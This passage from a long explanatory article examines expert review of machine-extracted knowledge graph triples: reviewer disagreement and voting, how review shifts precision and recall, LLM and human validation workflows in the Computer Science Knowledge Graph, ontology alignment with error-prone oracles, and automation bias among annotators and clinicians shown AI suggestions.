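The same doubt applies to agreement on extracted triples, since the reviewers always see the machine's proposal. A team can have people annotate some passages from scratch for comparison, and can keep reviewers from influencing one another. TripleGrader hides other people's scores until a grader has rated the triple, and Xie and colleagues' experts worked without seeing each other's labels or a model judge's verdict.

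### Why reviewers disagree, and what a vote does about it

Many teams settle disagreements by majority vote. The heart failure and computer science teams both treated the view of two out of three experts as the truth. With three reviewers and two options, there is a majority for every triple.

Majority voting works well when reviewers make independent mistakes. If each of three reviewers accepts 20% of wrong triples, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority accepts only 10.4%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority still accepts 20%. Most disagreements have causes other than random mistakes, and voting affects each kind of disagreement differently.

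Unclear guidelines are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In Xie and colleagues' study, two experts at first agreed on only 55% of triples because one was consistently stricter. After rescoring the triples under written rules, they agreed on 92%. They then agreed on 94% of 100 new triples, so the improvement extended beyond the first batch.

Even with the rules, the experts still disagreed on some triples. The reported totals imply that each expert rejected three of the first 51 triples, but that they agreed on only one of those rejections. Xie and colleagues attribute the low kappa of 0.29 for this batch to the shortage of wrong triples. That is fair, but it also means that the batch provides very little evidence that the experts could agree on errors. Of the 100 new triples, both experts rejected four and they split on six.

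Voting on each item can hide an unclear guideline. If two of three reviewers happen to be strict, their reading wins, and a different panel may decide the next batch the other way. It is better to vote on the rule itself. When Vollmar and colleagues' model kept mislabelling certain types, they used examples to poll the curators anonymously on questions such as what should count as a "mutant", then updated the annotations to match the majority's answer.

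Missing context causes a different kind of disagreement. A reviewer who has read the darvexin passage will reject (darvexin, treats, rheumatoid arthritis), because the triple omits the condition about kidney function. Two colleagues who see only the triple will probably accept it and outvote the reviewer who knew about the condition. Adding reviewers won't help unless they see the passage too.

Reviewers also need a way to report that they can't tell. In *Text mining and expert curation to develop a database on psychiatric diseases*, experts who checked links between genes and diseases could choose "Not Clear". A third expert reviewed disagreements, and two more experts looked at cases that both original reviewers had found unclear. A link entered the database only if at least two experts agreed that the publication supported the link or agreed that the publication reported no association.

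Unequal expertise can make a vote worse than a single opinion. In *Evaluating the predictive accuracy of curated biological pathways in a public knowledgebase*, three curators predicted the effects of disturbing biological pathways in 100 test cases. The two with more experience agreed on 97, while the third agreed with them on 81 and 84. A vote here would side with experience whenever those two agreed. (They had also both helped to prepare the test material, which may explain some of their agreement.)

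But a majority vote can be less accurate than the panel's best member. If one expert accepts 5% of wrong triples and two novices each accept 40%, the majority accepts 18.4%, even when their mistakes are independent. Something similar happened when Xie and colleagues combined four extraction models. Facts that at least two models had extracted matched reference databases 35.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the best single model. Only facts extracted by all four did better, at 42.3%, but these were about 4% of the facts, and the gain was within the margin of error.

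Finally, the facts themselves may be contested. The two scholars in Miller and colleagues' study had a kappa of just 0.18, which the paper attributes to the material. Whether a commentator "identifies" a divine attribute with one of the ten divine powers of Kabbalah, or only "associates" the two, is a matter of interpretation. If reviewers settle such a question by vote, the graph records the panel's opinion as fact.

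A low kappa doesn't by itself show that a question is contested. Xie and colleagues' experts started with an even lower kappa, 0.05, and written rules resolved most of their disagreements. A better test is whether knowledgeable reviewers still disagree when they have clear rules and read the same passage.

### When the graph should keep the disagreement

If the disagreement remains after that test, the graph should record it with its sources. Recording every split vote would make ordinary misreadings look like scholarly disputes.

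Sometimes reviewers agree even though the sources contradict each other. In the texts Miller and colleagues used, one commentator identifies the term *da'at* with the divine power Tif'eret, and another with Yesod. Both triples are correct as reports of what each commentator wrote. The graph can store both, each linked to its own passage, so no one has to decide which commentator was right.

If reviewers disagree about what a passage means, the graph can store both readings with the passage and the reviewers' decisions. It can also store a weaker relation that both reviewers accept, which is less informative but less likely to be wrong. Miller and colleagues' experts judged 44% of the "symbolizes" relations wrong, but only 12% of the "associated with" relations.

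Storing sources is already practical on a large scale. Acharya and colleagues' climate graph lists every paper that asserts a link, with the passage from each. *CS-KG 2.0* also counts the papers behind each triple, and precision was 72% overall but more than 91% for triples with over ten papers.

However, a count of supporting papers doesn't record disagreement. A claim that ten papers support and ten dispute would get the same count as one that ten support and none dispute. To represent a dispute, a graph also needs a way to store denials, like the psychiatric database's "No association" label. The count may include papers that aren't independent, since the climate graph doesn't distinguish the paper that introduced a finding from those that repeat it.

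## Does expert review make the graph more accurate?

Reviewers make mistakes, so they remove some correct triples along with the wrong ones. A small model shows when this trade is worth making. Suppose a graph has precision p and recall r, and its reviewers keep a share s of the correct triples and reject a share q of the wrong ones. If they can only accept or reject, then:

precision after review = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − q))

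recall after review = rs

The numerator of the first formula counts the correct triples that reviewers keep, and the denominator counts all the triples they keep. Precision rises whenever s is larger than 1 − q, so reviewers only need to keep a larger share of the correct triples than of the wrong ones. Recall cannot rise, because s is at most 100%.

As the graph gets more accurate, reviewers also discard more correct triples for each wrong one they remove. The table shows what happens to 1,000 triples when reviewers keep 90% of the correct ones and reject 80% of the wrong ones.

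| Precision before | Precision after | Correct triples lost | Wrong triples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50 | 400 |
| 75% | 93% | 75 | 200 |
| 90% | 98% | 90 | 80 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99 | 8 |

In the cleanest graph, these fairly good reviewers throw away about twelve correct triples for every wrong one they remove.

F1 gives a simple limit on how many mistaken rejections a graph can absorb. It can be written as:

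F1 = 2 × correct triples in the graph / (all triples in the graph + all correct triples that exist)

Each rejection lowers the bottom of this fraction by one, and each mistaken rejection also lowers the top by two. F1 therefore rises only if the share of rejections that are mistaken is less than half the F1 before review. For a graph with an F1 of 75%, that limit is 37.5%. The limit shows how good reviewers have to be if both false and missing claims matter. F1 doesn't suit every purpose, though, because a false claim about a drug may do more harm than a missing one.

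### Nine workflows for one graph

*Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì et al., 2025) tests review on the Computer Science Knowledge Graph. *SCICERO* (Dessì, Osborne et al., 2022) describes the software that built this graph from 6.7 million papers. The software extracts triples, merges duplicate entities and relations, and then applies two automatic checks.

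The first check passes any triple supported by about five or more papers. For the rest, a small language model predicts whether each triple is correct. The model is trained on well-supported triples and corrupted copies of them. The second check removes any remaining triples that break the ontology's type rules.

The gold standard has 3,600 triples from three subfields: information retrieval, language processing and machine learning. It contains 600 triples from each of six groups: very well supported, well supported, poorly supported but accepted, discarded by the language model, discarded by the ontology check, and randomly corrupted. Three senior researchers labelled every triple, and the majority decided. (*CS-KG 2.0* used a different sample of the same size.)

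An earlier paper by the same team, *Enhancing Scientific Knowledge Graph Generation Pipelines with LLMs and Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), reports that precision rose from 54% to 75% after the automatic checks, while recall fell from 95% to 79%. These figures apply only to the sample, which gives all six groups equal weight, and not to the whole graph. The recall figures also leave out any fact that the software never extracted from the papers.

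Tsaneva and colleagues then added people, a language model or both at different points in the pipeline. They ran each workflow on the full sample with simulated reviewers, and on 600 of the triples with newly recruited people. The table shows precision, recall and F1, in that order. Where a workflow uses a language model, the figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Workflow | 3,600 triples, simulated reviewers | 600 triples, new reviewers | Human checks among the 600 |
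|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline, automatic checks only | 75 / 79 / 77% | 73 / 77 / 75% | 0 |
| People check every triple, with no automatic checks | 88 / 87 / 87% | 77 / 55 / 64% (estimate) | 600 |
| People check every triple that passed | 93 / 71 / 81% | 81 / 42 / 56% | 300 |
| People check only the poorly supported triples that passed | 83 / 77 / 80% | 77 / 67 / 72% | 100 |
| The same, while the model checks the well-supported ones | 87 / 69 / 77% | 81 / 57 / 67% | 100 |
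| Model rechecks poorly supported triples, people settle its disagreements with the pipeline | 78 / 86 / 82% | 75 / 83 / 79% | 75 |
| The same, but only for triples the pipeline discarded | 75 / 87 / 81% | 73 / 84 / 78% | 50 |
| Model checks every triple that passed | 81 / 69 / 75% | 80 / 63 / 71% | 0 |
| Model rechecks poorly supported triples and has the last word | 74 / 87 / 80% | 74 / 85 / 79% | 0 |
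| Model checks every triple, with no other checks | 61 / 85 / 71% | 61 / 81 / 69% | 0 |

The team ran GPT-4o in May 2024, Claude in January 2025, and Llama 3.3 70B in February 2025. Each model judged the triples three times, in batches of 100 and without seeing any source text, and the team used its majority answer. All three models are now old, so their results probably understate what current language models can do.

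### Simulated reviewers and real ones

The most thorough way to add people to the existing pipeline is to have them check every triple that passed the automatic checks. In the simulation, this raised precision from 75% to 93% and F1 from 77% to 81%, but lowered recall from 79% to 71%.

Running the model backwards gives the simulated reviewers' accuracy. Recall fell to 71/79 of its old value, so the reviewers kept about 90% of the correct triples. From the precision formula, they then must have rejected about 80% of the wrong ones. About 28% of their rejections were mistakes, well below the limit of 38.5% for this graph.

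But the simulation overstates the reviewers' accuracy. For each triple, it used one of the three senior researchers' labels, picked at random, as the reviewer's decision. That label was also one of the three votes that had determined the correct answer.

If the three researchers had labelled every triple by tossing a coin, they would still have appeared 75% accurate. They would have been unanimous on a quarter of the triples, where any label picked matches the majority. On the rest they would have split two to one, and the label picked would have matched the majority two times out of three. Tsaneva and colleagues used a single label instead of the majority to limit this bias, but only reviewers who had no part in the gold standard could remove it.

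The reviewers were four advanced doctoral researchers with a background in computer science or equivalent. For each triple, they saw the types of its two entities and a list of its source papers, and they could look up those papers and others. One reviewer judged each triple and called in a second when in doubt. If the two couldn't agree after discussing it, a third cast the deciding vote.

When these reviewers checked the 300 triples that had passed, precision against the gold standard rose only from 73% to 81%, while recall fell from 77% to 42% and F1 from 75% to 56%. By that standard, review left a smaller share of errors in the graph but made it much less useful, because it also removed many correct triples.

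Based on the model, these reviewers kept about 55% of correct triples and rejected about 65% of wrong ones. They removed roughly 53 wrong triples and 100 correct ones, so about two thirds of their rejections were mistakes, above the 37.5% limit for this graph.

In the team's earlier paper, simulated reviewers checked the same 300 triples and reached 93% precision and 69% recall, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the difference.

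GPT-4o also did better than the new reviewers. When it checked every triple that had passed, precision was 85% and recall was 59%. That corresponds to rejecting about 63% of the wrong triples, roughly as many as the doctoral researchers did, while keeping 77% of the correct ones. Only the human reviewers had access to the papers, and Tsaneva and colleagues call the result surprising.

### Was the gold standard right?

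A "mistake" in these results means a disagreement with the gold standard, which may itself be wrong in places. When simulated reviewers labelled all 3,600 triples, the label picked contradicted the majority of the three researchers about 12% of the time. This can happen only when the researchers split, and then only one time in three, so about 35% of the gold-standard labels must have been decided by a two-to-one vote.

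Some of the triples would be hard for anyone to judge. The examples shown to the new reviewers included (information integration, acquires, patient address) and (semantic profile representation, acquires, document classification). A reviewer could reasonably reject these as false or accept them as clumsy versions of statements in the paper.

The new reviewers disagreed with the gold standard on about 43% of the triples they checked in this workflow, which gives a kappa of only about 0.15. They accepted about 35% of the wrong triples. Strict reviewers should have rejected nearly all of these, so strictness like that of one of the two immunotherapy experts in Xie and colleagues' study probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Tsaneva and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from the difference between senior and junior researchers, and say that other causes need investigation.

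Finding out who was right would require checking the disputed triples against their source papers. If the gold standard were wrong about many of these triples, the doctoral researchers would look more accurate and the loss of recall would be smaller. It would probably not disappear, because there are so many disagreements.

This is one test, with four reviewers and one graph, so it can't show how well experts usually do. It does show that a workflow can look good in a simulation and fail with real people. The table has another example, in which having people check only the poorly supported triples raised F1 from 77% to 80% in the simulation but lowered it from 75% to 72% with the new reviewers.

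### Asking people only when the checkers disagree

Tsaneva and colleagues got better results by relying less on human review. In one workflow, a second language model rechecks poorly supported triples, including those that the pipeline's own language model had discarded, but not triples supported by many papers. The workflow keeps the two models' answer if they agree and has a person decide if they don't.

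With the new reviewers, this took 61 to 75 human checks for the 600 triples, depending on the language model. F1 rose from 75% to 77–79%, and neither precision nor recall fell with any of the three models.

With Claude, recall rose from 77% to 83% because reviewers also saw triples that the pipeline had discarded and could restore them. They could still only accept or reject triples, so recall can't exceed that of the original extraction, which was 95% on the full sample.

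However, the people seem to have contributed little to this improvement. Tsaneva and colleagues also ran a version in which the language model settled its own disagreements with the pipeline:

| Language model | New reviewers decide: F1 | Model decides: F1 | Simulated reviewers decide: F1 | Model decides, full sample: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 77% | 81% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 79% | 82% | 80% |
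| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 77% | 82% | 79% |

With the new reviewers, human decisions added at most one point, which could easily be chance in a sample of 600. Most of the gain came from a second automatic opinion. The simulated reviewers added two to four points, so people may still be worth including if they are good enough. However, the simulation overstates how good they are.

Under this method, reviewers decide only about one triple in eight, which limits both the damage that poor reviewers can do and the errors that good ones can fix. About a quarter of the triples in the final graph were still wrong, and no person had looked at most of these, because the checkers agreed about them or because many papers appeared to support them. Even so, checking just a tenth of the full graph would take more than four million human decisions.

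### How many mistakes can review tolerate?

Researchers in ontology alignment, a related field, have deliberately varied reviewers' error rates. Ontology alignment means finding entries in two ontologies that stand for the same thing, such as "alveolus epithelium" in a list of mouse anatomy and "Alveolar_Epithelium" in a list of human anatomy. Each proposed pair is called a mapping. A reviewer accepts or rejects mappings much as they would triples, but judges only whether two entries mean the same thing, not whether a fact is true.

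The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) runs a regular contest for alignment software. In its interactive track, the software can query a simulated expert that answers from a gold standard. Since 2015 the organisers have also made this expert answer wrongly at random, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the model, a 20% error rate means s and q are both 80%.

*User validation in ontology alignment* (Li et al., 2019) reports results for six systems on the anatomy task. The table gives their F1 scores without an expert and at each error rate, using 2018 results where they exist and 2015 results for ServOMBI and JarvisOM.

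| System | Mappings checked by a perfect expert | No expert | 0% errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMap | 35 | 89.5% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| AML | 240 | 94.1% | 95.6% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 92.9% |
| LogMap | 1,164 | 87.7% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| ALIN | 1,448 | 75.6% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| ServOMBI | 1,128 | 75.2% | 76.3% | 71.1% | 65.9% | 59.7% |
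| JarvisOM | 7 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 68.4% | 60.1% | 49.3% |

(For ServOMBI at 10%, the paper prints the same F1 as at 20%. The figure here comes from its precision and recall.)

A perfect expert improved every system, but the error rate at which an expert began to make results worse varied widely. AML was already very accurate, so an expert who was wrong 20% of the time made it slightly worse. LogMap got worse when the expert was wrong 30% of the time. ALIN and JarvisOM started with such low F1 scores that even the least accurate expert improved them.

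Review by an expert who made only 10% errors slightly lowered ServOMBI's F1. Li and colleagues calculate that ServOMBI would have reached 72% if every mapping it found had been accepted, but with the expert it reached 71%. The expert reviewed every mapping, and about 85% of them were correct, so there were many chances to reject a correct one. About 38% of the expert's rejections were mistakes, just over the 36% limit above which rejections lower F1 in this case.

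A single wrong answer from an expert can also affect many mappings. JarvisOM asked only seven or eight questions and used the answers to train the software that classified all the other mappings. This saves a great deal of work, but F1 was 26 points lower with the worst expert than with the perfect one. AML, which applied each answer only to the mapping in question, lost less than three points. The same risk arises in a knowledge graph whenever software uses one human decision to accept or reject a whole group of triples.

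*Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) concludes that experts with error rates of up to 30% still benefit alignment systems. This is too generous as a general rule, since three of the six systems here were worse off at 30%. If the gold standard is right, the doctoral researchers who checked the computer science triples had error rates above 30%, rejecting about 45% of the correct triples and accepting about 35% of the wrong ones.

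Researchers have since tried language models in the expert's place. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) had LogMap send the mappings it was unsure about to a language model, in nine biomedical tasks. On average, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept 82% of the correct mappings and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LogMap on its own kept 85% but rejected only 24%.

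This was a large improvement on the doubtful mappings but made only a small difference overall. On average, precision rose from 81.1% to 85.1%, recall fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, and F1 rose from 73.7% to 74.9%. In one task, matching an anatomy ontology to a large clinical vocabulary, the model kept only 48% of the correct mappings and F1 fell.

Some of the other models were poor filters because they approved most mappings, right or wrong. On the anatomy task, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept 99% of the correct mappings, so recall barely fell, but it rejected only 32% of the wrong ones.

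In most of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash helped LogMap about as much as a simulated expert with a 20% error rate did. Lushnei and colleagues tested no human experts, so this doesn't show that Gemini is as good as a human expert who is wrong 20% of the time. The simulated experts are equally likely to be wrong about every mapping, while real people make more mistakes on difficult ones. LogMap sends experts only the uncertain mappings, so a person who is wrong 20% of the time overall could be wrong much more often on those.

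## When do reviewers accept the machine's mistakes?

The simulated experts in the ontology alignment contest make mistakes at random. Real reviewers see the machine's answer before they give their own, which can make them more likely to agree with it. In the model of review used above, this would raise *s*, the share of correct triples that reviewers keep, but lower *q*, the share of wrong triples that they reject.

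### Deference, anchoring and plausible errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them to.

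A reviewer of the darvexin graph could make both kinds of error. The passage states that fluconazole raises the level of darvexin, so a reviewer who has read it and still approves the reversed triple makes an error of commission. A reviewer who approves or corrects all seven triples but never notices the missing warfarin warning makes an error of omission.

Anchoring occurs when a first suggestion, from a machine or a person, shifts a later judgment toward it. A reviewer who learns that a colleague scored a triple at 9 out of 10 may score it higher than they otherwise would.

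Reviewers also approve wrong triples because they look right. A reviewer who knows little about darvexin might accept the false claim that it causes pleural effusion, whether a language model or a medical student wrote it. Trusting the machine less would not give this reviewer the knowledge needed to see the mistake.

Experiments can partly separate these causes by changing what people see. If people don't know which items came from a machine, deference to machines can't explain their mistakes. If they follow a suggestion just as often when nobody tells them it came from AI, anchoring is the more likely cause.

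### Flaws that only confident experts noticed

DRAGON-AI, which drafts ontology entries, also defines each term. In *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024), 24 ontology editors and curators scored definitions of the same terms written by three language models and by human curators. The terms came from nine ontologies, on subjects such as cells, diseases and food. The evaluators didn't know who or what had written each definition. They scored it from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable, and could also rate their confidence in the score.

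The human definitions averaged 4.07 for overall quality, and those of the best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 3.63. The gap was wider where evaluators were more confident (correlation 0.973) and vanished at the lowest level of confidence.

Several evaluators said they felt the AI was "gaslighting" them, and Toro and colleagues informally call the result the gaslighting effect. The evaluators didn't know which definitions the AI had written, so they couldn't have been deferring to a machine. They missed flaws that seemed plausible, and might have missed similar ones in a careless person's work.

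The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the confidence scale has only five levels and 0.973 presumably describes a line through five averages. Cause could run in both directions, since finding a clear flaw in a definition may make an evaluator more confident. Toro and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to trick novice editors, but they compared levels of confidence rather than experience, and an experienced editor can be unsure about an unfamiliar term.

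Even so, the result is a reason for teams to record how confident each reviewer is. Approval from a reviewer who reports low confidence is weak evidence that a triple is correct.

### When people see the model's labels first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what happens when people do see a model's suggestions, in an experiment where 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people annotated each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

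One group worked without help. A second saw GPT-4's labels after the excerpt, under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list under "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth group got an answer form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

The suggestions didn't save time. Workers without help took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and those with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, although some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

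The workers' labels also moved much closer to the model's. The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of workers chose rose from 40% without help to 81–87% with suggestions. Agreement among all five workers on GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the form had those labels already highlighted.

The suggestions strongly influenced workers whether or not the heading mentioned AI, which suggests that much of the effect was anchoring. Workers may still have guessed that the unlabelled suggestions came from software, or assumed that the researchers had approved them.

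Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against each set of human labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. For "Health Education & Support", F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

A shift like this can alter research findings as well as a model's score. Workers without help found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Workers who saw the plain list of suggestions found 19, which made an uncommon motive look fairly common.

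The participants were crowdworkers applying subjective labels, and many excerpts had no single right answer, so the experiment measures how far suggestions move people's judgments but not how often people accept a clear mistake. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist suggestions better. The two Argo curators kept nearly all of the software's chemical names, which suggests that experts don't always do so.

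The same inflation could occur when the builders of a knowledge graph use reviewed triples as a gold standard for their own extraction software. If the reviewers shifted their judgments towards the software's answers, its measured precision and recall would both be too high.

### Experts who received wrong advice

Researchers in medicine have tested experts more directly by planting errors in the advice they were given. None of these experiments involved knowledge graphs, but the experts' answers could be scored against correct ones.

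In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

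| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

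The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have made the inexperienced radiologists more accurate and the very experienced ones only about one percentage point less accurate.

However, the radiologists never read mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The gap between the last two columns therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about as much.

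In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 without AI to 14 with it. Very experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

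Doctors can also go wrong when they are free to ignore the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

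Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning in each case. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, a difference of 18 points after adjustment.

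These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted losses on those cases were about twice as large, at 28 and 37 points. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

This trial compared flawed advice with good advice but had no group without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Correct AI advice raised their accuracy above baseline, and incorrect advice lowered it below baseline.

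Some evidence comes from computerised medicine outside such tests. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients got unnecessary drugs as a result.

### How much does expertise protect?

Experience helped reviewers resist the machine's mistakes in both imaging studies, but to different degrees. Very experienced readers were not swayed by false aneurysm findings, but very experienced radiologists still often put mammograms in the wrong category. Differences between individuals could explain much of this, since the mammogram group had only five radiologists and the aneurysm group apparently had three readers.

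Knowledge of the exact subject may matter more than years in the profession. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on images of cancer. Residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging were about equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. The early-stage residents also struggled to categorise cancers when the AI was right, so part of their trouble was a lack of skill.

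A doctor who reviews a large medical graph will often check facts outside their specialty. A heart specialist checking triples about skin disease may accept the machine's mistakes almost as readily as a novice. DRAGON-AI's evaluators were also worst at telling good definitions from flawed ones when they felt least sure.

### What else makes errors easier to miss

Rare errors probably make reviewers less watchful. Someone who has approved 50 correct triples in a row has good reason to expect the next to be correct. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this effect when they began with ten correct suggestions. But none of these experiments varied how often the machine was wrong, so they can't show how much rarity matters. Their error rates in the main test were 30% and 50%, far above those of a good knowledge graph. A reviewer of a graph with 98% precision would see one wrong triple in 50, and might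 catch a smaller share of the errors than these doctors did.

Reviewers with a heavy workload have a reason to save effort, and they can do so by accepting the machine's suggestions. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that people with an automated aid are less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. An eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* supports this for errors of omission. Radiologists looked less at cancer cases that the AI had marked as normal, and their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%.

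People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A reviewer can confirm "darvexin causes nausea" by reading half a sentence, but may need to find and understand several papers to confirm a triple about gene regulation. Reviewers are therefore likely to check the hardest triples least, unless the team allows more time for them.

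Fluent wording is a more speculative cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose makes people trust language models too much, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026) attributes the same warning to opinion and survey papers.

A bare triple contains almost no prose, so fluency should matter less in a knowledge graph than in a chatbot's answer. But a triple can still look more certain than its source, because it can easily lose conditions and words such as "may". Fluency matters again if the tool adds a written explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

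A displayed confidence score can help or harm reviewers, depending on whether it is lower for wrong answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. Showing the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation by three other models raised the physicians' scores by 7.6 points. Such a rating misleads reviewers when the models make the same mistake, as Hu and colleagues' extraction models sometimes did.

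### Why other studies found no harm

Many teams that annotate clinical text use pre-annotation, in which software marks the text before a person corrects it. Studies often find that this helps.

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026) reports that people extracting data from patient records were faster and at least as accurate with a language model's suggestions. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two annotators marked personal details in pathology reports. Pre-annotation sped them up and made little difference to quality. Lingren and colleagues (2014) also found that pre-annotation saved time when people marked medical terms in clinical trial announcements, and that it caused no measurable bias.

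*The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* found higher annotation quality with pre-annotation. F1 was 0.896 with CLEAN, a tool that pre-annotates, and 0.820 with BRAT, an ordinary annotation tool. The difference in time was not statistically significant. The tools also have different interfaces, which may account for some of the gain in quality.

The results were better partly because people working alone miss things. The bowel disease study suggests that a reviewer searching many notes by hand may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a fact. Good suggestions point out such facts. They help most when the answer is easy to confirm once found, as with a name, a date or a past operation. Judging a mammogram or a subjective label remains hard even with a suggestion.

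These studies also averaged quality over all the annotations, most of which the software may have got right, so the average could improve even if reviewers became much worse at catching errors. The medical experiments, by contrast, either scored the wrong suggestions separately or deliberately made them common.

Suppose a text contains 100 facts and the software gets 95 of them right. A person working from scratch correctly records 86 of those 95 and four of the five the software got wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. With the software's suggestions, the same person gets 94 of the 95 right but only one of the other five. Their accuracy rises to 95% even though they catch fewer of the software's errors.

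A team could therefore find no bias in its averages even if its reviewers approve most of the machine's mistakes. To detect this, the team has to examine the wrong suggestions separately. The CLEAN study lists the effect of pre-annotation accuracy among the things it did not test.

### Reviewing suggested drug interactions

In *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues (2016) counted annotators' responses to wrong suggestions in a task close to reviewing triples. One drug expert and three students with some training in chemistry recorded drug interactions from official drug labels, stating which drug affected which and whether the label asserted or denied the interaction. In one round, they corrected the suggestions of software that had proposed 135 interactions, of which only 42 matched the gold standard.

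| | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 93) | Correct suggestions rejected (of 42) | Missed interactions added (of 109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 23 | 50 |
| Student 1 | 5 | 11 | 63 |
| Student 2 | 7 | 11 | 66 |
| Student 3 | 5 | 13 | 60 |

(A rejection here includes any change that stopped the entry from matching the gold standard.)

None of the users showed much automation bias in the form of commission errors, which means accepting the software's mistakes. The software was wrong more than twice as often as it was right, so they had good reason to distrust it, and they complained about having to delete its false suggestions. They also had the text in front of them. These conditions are nearly the opposite of those in the mammography experiment, but with so many differences and only four people, it's impossible to tell which difference mattered.

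The expert accepted none of the wrong suggestions but rejected more than half of the correct ones. If we count only the suggestions that reviewers kept, not the interactions they added, the expert's review lowered F1 from 29% to 22%. The students accepted a few errors but still raised it to between 31% and 33%. Hochheiser and colleagues suggest that the expert may have applied the guidelines too strictly or relied on outside knowledge when the task was to record what the label stated.

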